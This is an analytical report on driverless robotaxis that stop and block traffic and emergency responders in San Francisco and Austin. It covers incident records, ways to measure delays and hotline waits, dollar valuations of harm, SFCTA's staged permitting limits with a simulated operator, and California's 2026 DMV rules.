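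The fire department's dispatch records contain three cases. At the substation, firefighters had to move the Waymo themselves to make room for other units. On Grant Avenue, the city sent Waymo an electronic message at 5:32 p.m. to avoid the area. A crew reached the fire there at 5:36, but a Waymo then blocked an additional unit on its way. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with the company. In the third case, an ambulance on its way to a call near Natoma and 7th streets met a disabled Waymo, and the city said the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

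The two sides also disagree about how often responders had to move cars. Waymo knew of two cases between noon and 11 p.m. The city documented at least four between 2 p.m. and midnight, and thought the true number was probably much higher. The hour before midnight, which only the city's count covers, might explain part of the gap. Matching the city's reports to Waymo's logs by time and place would resolve the disagreement, but the city does not have the logs.

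Nobody has published a figure for stranded passengers. The CPUC asked Waymo whether there had been riders in the stopped cars. Waymo replied by describing how riders can contact support and leave a car, but gave no number.

### The fire department's reports from 2023

San Francisco's firefighters were filing reports on driverless cars long before the blackout. At the end of May 2023, the city gave the CPUC a summary of 18 incidents, which fire officials described as a subset. At the August hearing, Nicholson corrected the department's count for the year from 50 to 55 because five more reports had come in over the weekend.

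Nicholson and colleagues sorted the reports into five types. Two covered cars that stopped and blocked either the way to an emergency or the entrance to a fire station. The other three covered bad driving: hitting or nearly hitting crews and equipment, entering fire operations, and moving unpredictably near a response. In October, SFCTA showed its board an updated breakdown that ran to 27 September.

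Individual reports are more informative than the totals. Mission Local (2023) published extracts from several. On 5 June a Waymo blocked Engine 2 inside its station during an urgent call and took more than two minutes to move. Two days later a driverless car blocked the same engine. The crew reached a Waymo employee remotely, but it took more than eight minutes to get the car into manual mode. In another case, a Waymo stopped on narrow Julian Avenue and a fire truck had to back up and go round the block, which delayed it by four minutes, according to fire department records cited by The Frisc.

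Operators can miss such incidents even when their logs are accurate. In its letter on the DMV's draft rules, SFMTA (2025) argued that companies may be poor judges of when their cars are interfering with a crew. It described an overturned car near a freeway ramp, where firefighters found as many as five or six driverless vehicles stopped nearby. The crew could not tell whether the vehicles would move, so it built barriers to protect itself and the injured. Building the barriers took time from the rescue, but the operator's log would record only several stopped cars. The agency suggested that the DMV use reports from emergency crews to check whether companies' reports are complete.

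### Why a blocked ambulance is not yet a measured delay

The delay to an ambulance is the difference between when it arrived and when it would have arrived without the car in its way. A video of the blockage doesn't show either of these times.

Suppose an ambulance is three minutes from a patient when it meets a stopped car. The driver waits one minute, reverses, and takes a five-minute detour, so the ambulance arrives after six minutes instead of three. If the car stays for another ten minutes after the ambulance has gone, the operator's log will show an 11-minute stop and a bystander's video may show a one-minute blockage, but the ambulance's delay is three minutes.

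The patient's delay may differ from the blocked vehicle's. If a second ambulance arrives on time by another street, the patient may lose no time. If a car traps an engine in its station and dispatchers send another from further away, the patient's delay depends on when the replacement arrives. On Grant Avenue, firefighters were already at the scene when the Waymo blocked the additional unit, so it delayed the reinforcement, not the first response.

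The arrival time is usually in the dispatch record, but the expected time has to be estimated, for example from the ambulance's position when it stopped and the speed of similar trips at that hour. During a blackout, the comparison should be with other trips that evening, because every vehicle was slower. If comparable trips took between 8 and 14 minutes and the blocked one took 20, the stop added between 6 and 12 minutes. Publishing that range would be more honest than picking a single figure.

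San Francisco's 40-minute figure for the ambulance delay near Natoma Street may include time the ambulance would have spent travelling anyway. Dispatchers sent the ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and 41 minutes later, at 5:55, staff were still asking Waymo when help would arrive. The city's filing does not give the arrival time, the expected length of the trip or the method of calculation. Subtracting a ten-minute trip would still leave a delay of half an hour.

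The blocked ambulance in Austin on 1 March 2026 is a weaker case. According to testimony reported by The Austin Chronicle, the first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m., the Waymo blocked Nueces Street about eight minutes later, and the ambulance took another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) found from the video that a police officer drove the car into a parking garage within two minutes of reaching it. The early press accounts that seemed to conflict were each partly right, because the ambulance left before an officer moved the car.

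Austin's emergency medical service said that the blockage had no significant impact on patient care. Its staff knew the response well, so their judgment deserves weight, but neither news report says when the ambulance arrived or estimates when it would have arrived by its original route. The delay could have been a few seconds or a few minutes.

A less famous blockage that night may have caused a longer delay. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances nearby when they found four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. They tried hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. Officials had expected the company to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from the scene, but it set up a much smaller exclusion zone.

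Austin's public dashboard of incidents cannot be used to measure either blockage. The dashboard had 230 entries in early March and 248 when the Chronicle reported on the testimony, but the entries include collisions and near misses, and the city does not independently verify them.

### What an average wait hides

A stop often lasts as long as it takes to reach someone who can end it. During the blackout, dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, an average of about five minutes per call. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged less than three and a half.

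Later accounts described the 53 minutes differently, just as they changed the number of vehicles. SFMTA described a 53-minute call, most of which the caller spent on hold. Cortese's press release referred to delays of up to 53 minutes, and Wilson spoke of "hour long wait times". The call was real, but there is no record of exactly how long the caller waited for an answer.

Two days before the blackout, San Francisco had asked the DMV for data on such waits. Its letter proposed that companies report monthly how many calls from dispatchers and crews they answered within 30 seconds, one minute, and two minutes, and how many took longer. Local emergency agencies could request the figures, and the DMV could consider them in permit decisions. The 30-second limit comes from state law.

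Two invented operators, each with 20 calls in a month, show why the city asked for a distribution.

| Wait before an answer | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 0 calls | 19 calls |
| 31 to 60 seconds | 20 calls | 0 calls |
| Over 1 and up to 2 minutes | 0 calls | 0 calls |
| Over 2 minutes | 0 calls | 1 call |
| **Average wait** | **60 seconds** | **60 seconds** |
| Longest wait | 60 seconds | 15 minutes 15 seconds |

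A answered every call in exactly 60 seconds. B answered 19 calls in 15 seconds each but left one caller waiting for more than 15 minutes. Both averaged 60 seconds, although A missed the 30-second limit every time and B missed it only once. A needs to answer routine calls faster, while B needs to find out what went wrong with one call.

A monthly average can hide an evening of long waits. Suppose a company answers 600 routine calls in 20 seconds each, and then, on an evening like the blackout, takes a total of 156 minutes to answer 31 more. Its average for the month is 34 seconds, only slightly above the legal limit.

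San Francisco's proposed bands would reveal that evening, but the top band, more than two minutes, groups a three-minute wait with a 53-minute one. Adding the longest wait, or further bands at 10 and 30 minutes, would easily fix this. The rules should also cover callers who give up. If a dispatcher hangs up after 12 minutes on hold, there is no pick-up time to report, and a company could leave the call out of its figures.

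A prompt answer to a call does not guarantee that the car moves. The crew of Engine 2 was already talking to a Waymo employee during its eight-minute wait in June 2023. SFMTA reported that San Francisco's crews have waited as long as 90 minutes for a company to send someone to a stopped vehicle. To capture waits like those, a hotline report would need to include the distribution of times from the first call until the street was clear, as well as the distribution of answer times.

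## Putting a price on a blocked minute

To judge how much a stop matters compared with a crash, we need to know more than how long the stop lasted and whom it delayed. One way to compare the two is to convert both to dollars, as US transport officials do when deciding whether a bridge or rail crossing is worth building. This works well for delayed traffic, less well for delayed ambulances, and poorly for frightened passengers.

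USDOT (2024), the US Department of Transportation's guidance on such calculations, gives values for crashes and for travellers' time, and refers to a method for valuing delays to ambulances and fire engines. But neither this guidance nor SFCTA's permitting framework, which sets separate limits for stops and collisions, combines the four harms of stopping into one dollar figure. An analyst who wants that figure has to add up separate estimates, some of which are guesses.

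### How a stopped car builds a queue

A stopped car usually leaves a street partly open, but fewer vehicles can get through. Suppose the blockage lasts T hours, q vehicles arrive each hour, and the street can carry c1 vehicles an hour during the blockage and c2 normally.

While the car is there, the queue grows by q − c1 vehicles an hour, so it contains (q − c1)T vehicles when the car moves. The queue then shrinks by c2 − q vehicles an hour, because new vehicles keep arriving as the old ones leave, and takes (q − c1)T / (c2 − q) hours to clear. Including the blockage itself, the queue lasts T(c2 − c1) / (c2 − q) hours.

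On a graph of queue length against time, this makes a triangle, and its area is the total delay in vehicle-hours. Half the base times the height gives:

**total delay = (q − c1)(c2 − c1)T² / (2(c2 − q))**

The formula holds when q lies between c1 and c2. If fewer than c1 vehicles arrive each hour, they all get past and no queue forms. If c2 or more arrive, the queue cannot clear until traffic eases.

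Suppose a stopped vehicle cuts a street's capacity from 1,200 vehicles an hour to 600, while 900 arrive each hour. If the stop lasts 10 minutes, 50 vehicles are waiting when it ends, and the queue takes another 10 minutes to clear. The total delay is about 8.3 vehicle-hours. If the stop lasts 20 minutes, 100 vehicles are waiting and the queue takes another 20 minutes to clear, so the total delay is about 33 vehicle-hours. Doubling the length of the stop quadruples the delay, because the queue is twice as long and lasts twice as long.

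The delay is even more sensitive to how busy the street is. This table keeps the same two capacities and changes only the traffic.

| Vehicles arriving per hour | 5-minute stop | 10-minute stop | 20-minute stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.4 vehicle-hours | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 900 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| 1,100 | 10.4 | 41.7 | 166.7 |

With 1,100 vehicles an hour instead of 700, the same stop causes 25 times the delay. A complete closure, like the one on Mission Street in 2022, also causes much more delay than a partial one. When 900 vehicles arrive an hour, a 10-minute stop causes 50 vehicle-hours of delay if nothing can pass, compared with 8.3 if the road is only partly blocked.

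The formula leaves out two effects that occur on real streets. Some drivers turn off before they reach the queue, which shortens it but sends traffic elsewhere. A long queue can also back up through the previous intersection and delay people who were never going to pass the stopped car. The formula is therefore better for comparing stops than for estimating the exact cost of one.

### From delay to dollars

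USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of training slides for grant applicants, uses $21.80 for an hour of one person's time and an average of 1.52 people per vehicle. Both figures come from the department's current guidance, in 2024 dollars. Multiplying them gives about $33 per vehicle-hour. At that rate, a 10-minute stop on the example street costs $276 and a 20-minute stop costs $1,105.

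One example in the slides is a rail crossing where 1,000 cars a day each wait two minutes. By the department's arithmetic, that delay costs drivers $1,105 a day, the same amount that one car costs other drivers by blocking a busy lane for 20 minutes.

The cost of each additional minute rises throughout the stop.

| Part of the stop | Added delay | Added cost | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes 0 to 5 | 2.1 vehicle-hours | $69 | $14 |
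| Minutes 5 to 10 | 6.3 | $207 | $41 |
| Minutes 10 to 15 | 10.4 | $345 | $69 |
| Minutes 15 to 20 | 14.6 | $483 | $97 |

A flat price per minute charges too little for long stops on busy roads and too much for short ones. If a city based the price on the 10-minute stop, at about $28 a minute, a company would pay $552 for a 20-minute stop that cost other drivers twice as much, and $138 for a 5-minute stop that cost them $69. The company would have too little reason to send someone quickly to a car that has already been stuck for a long time.

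The $21.80 figure is partly a convention. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) sets the value of time as a percentage of hourly income and gives upper and lower bounds for testing the result. California uses $16.45 per person-hour in 2021 dollars, or about $18.90 in 2024 dollars, according to a comparison published by the state's transport department (Caltrans, 2026). The state also assumes 1.15 people per car at peak times, compared with the federal 1.34. A 10-minute peak stop on the example street costs about $181 using California's figures and $243 using the federal ones.

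Bus riders need a separate count, because one bus with 45 people aboard carries as many travellers as 30 average cars. The 585 minutes that riders may have lost on Mission Street were worth about $213. Riders waiting further along the route would add to that, and USDOT values time spent waiting, or standing in a crowded bus, at twice the rate for ordinary personal travel.

These figures probably understate the cost of an unexpected delay. A commuter can leave early to allow for ordinary congestion, but not for a robotaxi that stops without warning. USDOT accepts that travellers may value predictable journeys highly, but it recommends no method for pricing that predictability.

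### Delays to emergency crews

The expected harm from a stop in emergencies is the chance that a responder needs the road, multiplied by the delay and by the harm per minute of delay. The harm per minute is best understood for cardiac arrest. *Predicting Survival From Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues, 1993) estimates that, among patients in King County, Washington, who had a relatively good chance of survival, that chance fell by 5.5 percentage points for each minute without any treatment. If a bystander was already giving CPR, each minute's delay to defibrillation and advanced care lowered it by about 3.2 points.

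Marathons are a closer comparison to a blocked street, because they close roads and slow ambulances. In *Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons* (2017), Jena, Mann and colleagues compared older patients admitted to hospital with heart attacks or cardiac arrests on marathon days and on other days. Morning ambulance journeys to hospital took 4.4 minutes longer on marathon days, and 28.2% of the patients died within 30 days, compared with 24.9% on other days. If the slower journeys caused the whole difference, each extra minute raised the death rate by about 0.75 percentage points. Other disruption on marathon days, such as trouble driving to hospital, may account for some of the difference.

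Analysts put these deaths on the same scale as traffic by using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose values the department updates each year, puts it at $13.7 million in 2024 dollars and $14.2 million in 2025 dollars.

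Assume that a stop has a 1% chance of delaying an ambulance by three minutes, and that 1% of ambulance calls are cardiac arrests in which nobody has begun treatment. The price of the stop then depends heavily on what the analyst already knows about it.

| What the analyst knows | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| A car stopped on the street | About $230 |
| It delayed an ambulance by three minutes | About $23,000 |
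| The patient was in untreated cardiac arrest | About $2.3 million |

The first figure suits a charge on every stop, and the second a charge on each confirmed obstruction. A regulator using both would charge twice for the same risk. The third figure falls to about $1.3 million if a bystander was giving CPR, and to about $310,000 if the rate from the marathon study is used, though that study covered a different group of patients.

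The example also gives no weight to the other 99% of calls, although minutes can matter for strokes, severe bleeding and choking. For fires, USDOT suggests adapting a method from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) but counting only direct property damage. Because FEMA designed the method for the complete loss of a fire station or hospital, USDOT warns analysts not to assume excessive delays. An analyst would do so by assuming, for example, that an ambulance waits for an entire train to pass when it could use another crossing nearby, as the ambulance in Austin took another street.

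The least reliable number in the calculation is the 1% chance that an ambulance needs the road. A city could estimate it for each street from the past routes of its ambulances and fire engines. The chance would be far higher outside a fire station than on a cul-de-sac, so using one average for both would badly misprice a blocked minute on either street.

### Passengers and dangerous places

Pricing a stranded passenger's lost time is easy but leaves out most of the harm. Caltrans notes that federal guidance doubles the value of time for waits, which makes an hour of waiting worth about $44. In January 2026, an attacker trapped three riders in a Waymo for six minutes. At that rate, their lost time was worth $13 in total, which is clearly too low a figure for the cost of the attack.

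Surveys could produce a better figure. USDOT already uses research on travellers' choices and stated preferences to value features that make them feel safer. It values surveillance cameras at a bus stop at 35 cents a trip and an emergency button at 26 cents. A researcher could ask robotaxi riders how large a discount they would want in return for a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stranded at night. An average answer of 5 cents would put the harm of each stranding at $500. People answer questions about rare events unreliably, so a city should treat the result as a rough weight. It might also set a higher weight for riders who cannot walk away, but that is an ethical judgement no survey can settle.

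The cost of a stop in an unsafe place is the chance that it causes a crash multiplied by the value of the crash. USDOT's average values, in 2023 dollars, are $9,500 for a crash that damages only property, $329,500 for one that injures someone, and $14.8 million for a fatal one. If a stop in an ordinary lane had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury crash, the crash risk would cost about $33. If a stop on rail tracks had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal crash, the risk would cost $14,800.

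Those probabilities are invented, but CPUC staff could estimate better ones. CPUC's reports link stops to federal crash reports, so staff could divide the number of crashes by the number of stops for each type of location. Crashes on tracks would probably be too rare for a reliable estimate, so a regulator would have to use data on human-driven cars stuck on crossings or choose a weight.

### Renting a lane

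Road builders already pay for blocking traffic. Under a lane rental contract, an American highway agency charges its contractor for every hour the contractor closes a lane, usually more at rush hour. The agency typically bases the rate on the estimated delay to drivers. The contractor can decide whether it is cheaper to work at night, hire a bigger crew or pay the charge.

Transport for London has applied the idea by charging utility companies and others that dig up its busiest roads at busy times. When the scheme began in 2012, the highest charge was £2,500 a day, or about £1.70 a minute over 24 hours. That is far less than the $28 a minute for a 10-minute stop on the example street, but the two are not directly comparable, because drivers can plan around signposted roadworks and the £2,500 was a legal maximum, not an estimate of the cost of delay on any particular road.

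Lane rental is a useful model because its price varies with place and time. A city could adapt it for driverless vehicles by setting a rate for each class of street and time of day, then raising the rate as the stop gets longer. The city would need to measure traffic on each class of street but would not have to calculate the queue behind each stopped car.

A contractor usually has to close a lane to repair a pipe, so the charge encourages it to choose a better time. A robotaxi company gains nothing from the stop itself, but it saves money by employing fewer remote assistants or local technicians, so a charge on its stops would have to be high enough to make hiring more of them worthwhile.

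### Comparing stops with crashes avoided

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At $329,500 per crash, avoiding 3.1 crashes per million miles is worth about $1.0 million. The costs of stopping would have to exceed that amount over the same distance to outweigh the benefits of safer driving.

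That estimate may be too high for two reasons. First, the human figure includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which are probably less serious than average. Leaving them out reduces the saving to about $620,000. Second, the figures count each vehicle in a crash separately, and the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. While the fleet is small, one safer car can prevent a whole crash, but in a city full of driverless cars, the same prevented crash could be counted several times. Also dividing by 1.8 reduces the saving to about $350,000.

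The comparison has other limits. Waymo produced it, although outsiders can reproduce it from public data and Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. It covers only surface streets, and Waymo has not driven enough miles to report a separate result for deaths. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves round a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, even if the stop helped to cause the crash.

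Even so, ordinary traffic delay is unlikely to cancel the benefit. With a saving of $1.0 million, the delay would cost as much as the avoided crashes only if a fleet made a 10-minute stop on the example street every 270 miles. With a saving of $350,000, the break-even rate would be one stop about every 800 miles. The strictest stage of SFCTA's framework allows one stop of more than two minutes every 8,000 miles. This calculation has no comparable figure for how often human drivers block a lane, for instance by double-parking, so it counts all of Waymo's stops but only the difference in crashes.

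A regulator usually has to decide whether a company should spend more to prevent stops, or which of two companies should be allowed to expand, rather than whether to allow driverless cars at all. The two invented operators from the opening comparison show how prices help with such decisions. The table assumes that all their stops happened on the example street and that each stop lasted exactly its operator's average.

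| Cost per million miles | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Property-damage collisions | $7,600 | $9,500 |
| Traffic delay from stops | $44,200 | $2,200 |
| **Total** | **$51,800** | **$11,700** |

A had ten times as many obstruction minutes as B, but its stops cost 20 times as much because they were also longer. For each collision that A avoided, its extra stops cost other travellers about $210,000, which is far more than the cost of a collision that only dents a bumper. If the collisions A avoided would have injured people, at $329,500 each, A would be the better operator. A would also be slightly better on a street where fewer than 600 vehicles arrive an hour, because no queue would form.

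Using the average length of stops leaves out part of their cost. If half of A's stops lasted 1 minute and half lasted 15, the average would still be 8, but the delay would be 77% greater, because the longest stops cause most of the delay. A regulator that wants to price stops therefore needs the length of each one.

### The case against a single scale

Adding the harms together can count some of them twice. Waymo says its crash figures include collisions in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. If a regulator charges for the risk of an unsafe stop and also subtracts those crashes from the company's safety benefit, it penalizes the company twice for the same harm. Front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. Waymo has 48% fewer of them than human drivers, a smaller reduction than for most other crash types. Some of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes may have followed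 unplanned stops, but the published totals do not separate these from crashes into a car waiting normally at a red light.

A regulator can also count the same delay more than once when several robotaxis stand in one queue, as some did during the December 2025 blackout. It can avoid this by recording a single blockage when several cars block the same street at the same time, and by subtracting any crash already counted elsewhere.

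False precision is harder to fix. Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout would have cost about $18,000 in traffic delay if each had lasted two minutes on the example street, and $440,000 if each had lasted ten. That 25-fold range comes from duration alone, and the number of ambulances nearby and how busy the streets were are also uncertain. A single total would hide this uncertainty, and an operator's lawyers could easily challenge it. Publishing a range for each harm would show which numbers need better evidence. If B is better than A across the whole range, the regulator can act without settling on one figure.

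More seriously, putting a price on very different harms makes them interchangeable. At $21.80 an hour, one death is equivalent to about 38 million people losing one minute each. Transport departments accept such trade-offs when they choose between road projects because their budgets are limited. But a family whose ambulance arrived late would reasonably object if the company offset the delay against faster bus trips across the city. The people who gain from fewer crashes also may not be the ones stuck on the bus, and USDOT recommends no method for weighting costs by who bears them.

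A company could also treat a price as permission. If blocking a fire station costs $23,000 and employing enough technicians to prevent it costs more, the company could decide to pay and carry on. Economists would reply that the price must be too low, but the evidence on emergency delay is too uncertain to show what the right price would be. The harm is also severe and often irreversible, so someone could die if the price is wrong.

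The objection is much weaker for ordinary traffic delay. Cities already let contractors pay to close lanes, and a price works reasonably well when many drivers each lose a few minutes. A firm limit is safer for ambulances, fire stations and rail tracks, and the regulator could use the dollar estimates to decide how much effort a company should make to stay below it. The regulator would then have two or three measures instead of one, but a company could not offset a blocked ambulance with savings elsewhere.

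## Writing stop rates into permits

A regulator can enforce a limit on stops by tying it to something operators want, such as permission to run more cars. SFCTA's permitting framework, which the agency's board approved 9–0 on 30 September 2025, is a detailed plan for this. An operator would begin with a small fleet on quiet streets and gain access to busier ones by keeping its crash and stop rates below set limits.

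The plan is not binding, and as of December 2026 neither the DMV nor the CPUC appears to have set a maximum stop rate.

### Five stages

SFCTA wrote the framework with advice from Missy Cummings of George Mason University and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University. It divides an operator's growth into five stages. The fleet caps depend on a city's population, and the table shows the caps for San Francisco.

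| Stage | Largest fleet | Area | Hours | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing with a safety driver | 340 cars | Few or no limits | Any | 65 mph |
| 2. Driverless pilot | 170 | Mainly quiet residential districts | Evening | 25 mph |
| 3. First commercial stage | 340 | Mainly quiet residential districts | Evening | 25 mph |
| 4. Second commercial stage | 1,700 | Everywhere except the urban core | Midday and evening | 35 mph |
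| 5. Third commercial stage | 3,400 | Few or no limits | Any | 65 mph |

Operators could carry passengers from stage 2 and charge fares from stage 3. They could use freeways only in stages 1 and 5, and in stages 2 to 4 they would have to stop operating in anything worse than light rain or fog. San Francisco's traffic is heaviest from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 3 to 6 p.m., mostly in the north-east of the city. A driverless car would not reach downtown streets until stage 5, when its operator had at least 5 million driverless miles on record.

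The fleet caps are high compared with current fleets. Waymo has about 1,200 cars in the Bay Area, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026). Even if all of them worked in San Francisco, they would fit under the stage 4 cap. Demotion to that stage would hurt Waymo mainly by barring its cars from downtown and the freeways, and from operating during part of the day.

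### The limits at each stage

To move to the next stage, an operator must drive a minimum distance and keep every rate below that stage's limit. SFCTA states the limits per 100 million miles. The table converts them to the average distance an operator would have to drive between events.

| To enter | Distance driven so far | Stop over 2 minutes | Stop over 15 minutes | Retrieval | First-responder obstruction |
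|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 2 million miles with a safety driver | 200 miles | 2,000 miles | 14,300 miles | 14,300 miles |
| Stage 3 | 1 million driverless miles | 600 | 5,900 | 33,300 | 33,300 |
| Stage 4 | 2 million driverless miles | 4,000 | 40,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Stage 5 | 5 million driverless miles | 8,000 | 77,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The last limit on stops over two minutes is 12,500 per 100 million miles, or one every 8,000 miles. In the framework's sample records, a car drives about 1,300 miles a month, so each car could make such a stop about twice a year and stay within the limit. A full fleet of 3,400 cars could make 18 a day.

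The stop limits tighten as the operator moves into busier streets, but the crash limits stay at 132 property-damage collisions, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. SFCTA took the crash limits from 2022 national averages for human drivers. It gives no human-driver figure for stops.

An operator that meets the limits for its current stage but not for the next one stays where it is. If it breaks a current limit, the regulator may put it on provisional status, move it back to an earlier stage or revoke its permit. The regulator would consider how serious the event was and who caused it. For example, it might do nothing if another driver caused a minor crash that no reasonable human could have avoided. The regulator would not have to publish a formula for these decisions, but it would have to justify and document each one.

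SFCTA calls the numbers placeholders, and the crash limits show why. Waymo estimates that the injury-crash rate for human drivers in the areas where it operates is five times the framework's limit of 75 injuries, and its own injury-crash rate is only a little below that limit. Because one crash can injure several people, Waymo might exceed the limit, which is meant to exclude companies that drive worse than humans. SFCTA accepts that national averages may not suit a particular city and that many human crashes go unreported.

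### A simulated operator

SFCTA tested the framework on an invented operator called Omicron because the public data on real ones were too limited. A simulation gave each car a daily mileage and a chance of crashing or stopping. The agency based the stop rates on local records of safety events and on news and social media reports. This test can show whether the rules produce sensible decisions from a given set of events, but it can't show that real operators could meet the limits, or that streets would be safe if they did.

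Omicron tested with safety drivers from January 2022 and began its driverless pilot in October 2023. The next month it had a collision that damaged property but injured nobody. It had driven only 308,638 driverless miles by the end of the quarter, so one collision put its rate at 324 per 100 million miles, above the limit of 132. Omicron went onto provisional status and had to report a falling rate every quarter.

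That failure is weak evidence of how well Omicron drove. An operator whose true rate was exactly at the limit would expect 0.41 collisions over the same distance and would have a 1 − e^(−0.41), or about 33%, chance of at least one. An operator with half that rate would still fail about 18% of the time. One that crashed three times as often as the limit allows would have a 29% chance of passing with no collisions.

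The condition for leaving provisional status is weak too. A single collision keeps any operator above the limit until it has driven about 758,000 miles, and the rate falls with every further mile without a crash. Omicron got back under the limit in May 2024 by driving more miles without another collision, and you can't tell from the rate whether it had also fixed anything.

Stop rates can be estimated more precisely because stops are much more common. Omicron made 63 stops of more than two minutes in the same 308,638 miles, while the limit for entering stage 3 would have allowed 515. If the stops were independent, its true rate was probably between 15,700 and 26,100 per 100 million miles. That whole range is far below the stage 3 limit but above the stage 5 limit of 12,500. After three months of driverless service, a regulator could therefore have warned Omicron that its stop rate was too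 high for stage 5.

Omicron entered stage 4 in January 2025. It could have entered stage 5 that October if its stop rate had fallen below 12,500 in time, but it had to wait until April 2027.

This is a large penalty for a fairly small number of stops. At 5 million miles, the limit allows 625. If Omicron had still been stopping at its starting rate for the stage, about 15,500 stops per 100 million miles, it would have had 775, or 150 too many. Avoiding those 150 would have opened downtown to its cars a year and a half earlier. That gives an operator a strong reason to hire more remote assistants or fix the software, and the regulator does not have to put a dollar value on a blocked bus.

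The experts who advised SFCTA distinguished between limiting the public's exposure to danger and proving statistically that a car is safe, and the agency says its framework is mainly for the first. An operator exactly at the fatality limit has a 94% chance of driving 5 million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record at that distance is almost no evidence of safety. The agency treats stops partly as an early sign of worse events. Its simulation provides no evidence for that link, but a limit on stops would be useful even if there were no link, because the stops themselves delay people.

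### What the rates would get wrong

A single outage could distort a fleet's stop rate for months. If a fleet made 1,500 stops of more than two minutes during one outage, it would use up the stage 5 allowance for 12 million miles. A fleet of 1,200 cars, each driving 1,300 miles a month, would take nearly eight months to cover that distance. Waymo reported a similar number of stops, 1,593, for the December 2025 blackout, although the CPUC's definition of a stop differs from SFCTA's.

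For Omicron, the effect would have been far worse, because the framework counts every stop since driverless service began. On the day it qualified for stage 5, it was 40 stops under the limit. An outage of 1,500 stops would have pushed its rate to about 20,000 per 100 million miles. At its average stop rate in stage 4, Omicron would then have needed about 240 million more miles to get back under the limit of 12,500, or close to 20 years at a million miles a month. A regulator would presumably waive the limit long before then, but the rule should work without a waiver.

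The outage should still count, because it would have blocked streets across the city. A regulator could measure the rate over the latest 5 million miles instead. The 1,500 stops would keep Omicron out of stage 5 for about five months and then drop out of the count. The regulator could also require an operator to explain any fleet-wide failure and show that it has fixed the cause before adding cars.

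Counting from the beginning also hides changes in an operator's performance. Omicron's rate over stage 4 alone was about 11,900, below the limit, but its earlier stops kept its total rate above the limit for most of that stage. Hiding a decline is more dangerous. By the end of the simulation, Omicron had driven 220 million miles and made about 5,500 fewer stops than the limit allowed. If it then drove 4 million miles a month and its stop rate tripled, it would make 1,200 stops a month where the limit allows 500, yet its total rate would not cross the limit for almost eight months. A rate over the latest 5 million miles would cross it within a week.

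A shorter period makes rare events harder to judge, so the regulator would need to choose a different period for each measure. For stops over two minutes, 5 million miles is plenty. An operator at the stage 5 limit would have 625 such stops over that distance, and chance alone would rarely change that count by more than 50.

The two stop counts also don't measure how long a stop lasts beyond 15 minutes. A car that blocks a lane for 16 minutes adds one to each count, and so does a car that blocks it for five hours. Over a million miles, the stage 5 limits allow 125 stops of more than two minutes, of which 13 may last more than 15 minutes. Two operators could both meet those limits exactly and still block lanes for very different total times.

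| Per million miles | Operator C | Operator D |
|---|---|---|
| 112 shorter stops | 3 minutes each | 14 minutes each |
| 13 longer stops | 16 minutes each | 5 hours each |
| **Total obstruction minutes** | **544** | **5,468** |

D blocks the street for ten times as long as C, but the framework would treat them the same. SFCTA's reporting template already includes each stop's duration in seconds, so a regulator could add a limit on obstruction minutes per million miles without collecting new data.

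A rate per mile also lets the total harm grow with the fleet. In the simulation, Omicron's stops per mile fell while the number of stops over two minutes kept rising, to about 22,000 by the end. Waymo's real-world crashes in Los Angeles similarly tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A falling rate is good evidence of better driving, but bus passengers are affected by how many cars block their route, which also depends on the fleet size. Only the framework's fleet caps limit the total.

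### What the DMV requires

California changed its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. The California State Assembly called the change the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing in 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a path from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing and then to commercial service. A company must drive at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a safety case.

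Before an operator could charge fares, SFCTA would ask for 40 times as many miles with a safety driver as the DMV does, and 20 times as many without one. The DMV's 50,000 miles are far too few to judge crashes, because an operator exactly at SFCTA's property-damage limit would have a 94% chance of completing them without a collision. But they are enough for a first check on stops, because an operator at the stage 3 limit would make more than 80 stops of over two minutes in that distance. The DMV could reject a very poor performer on that evidence, but its announcement sets no numerical limit that would require it to.

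Companies now have to report more to the California DMV, including figures on immobilizations, hard braking, system failures and miles travelled. According to its statement of reasons, the DMV receives operational data monthly or quarterly and can demand details of particular incidents on public roads. It also dropped its reports on disengagements, when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control, because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". SFCTA's framework still uses disengagements, with a limit of one every 200 miles for leaving stage 1. The DMV's system is better here, since a limit on precautionary takeovers could penalize careful test drivers.

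Police can also send a company a notice of noncompliance when its car commits a moving violation. The notice gives the DMV a record of bad driving that does not depend on the company's own reports. It may be less useful for recording stops, because a car standing in a lane may not be committing a moving violation.

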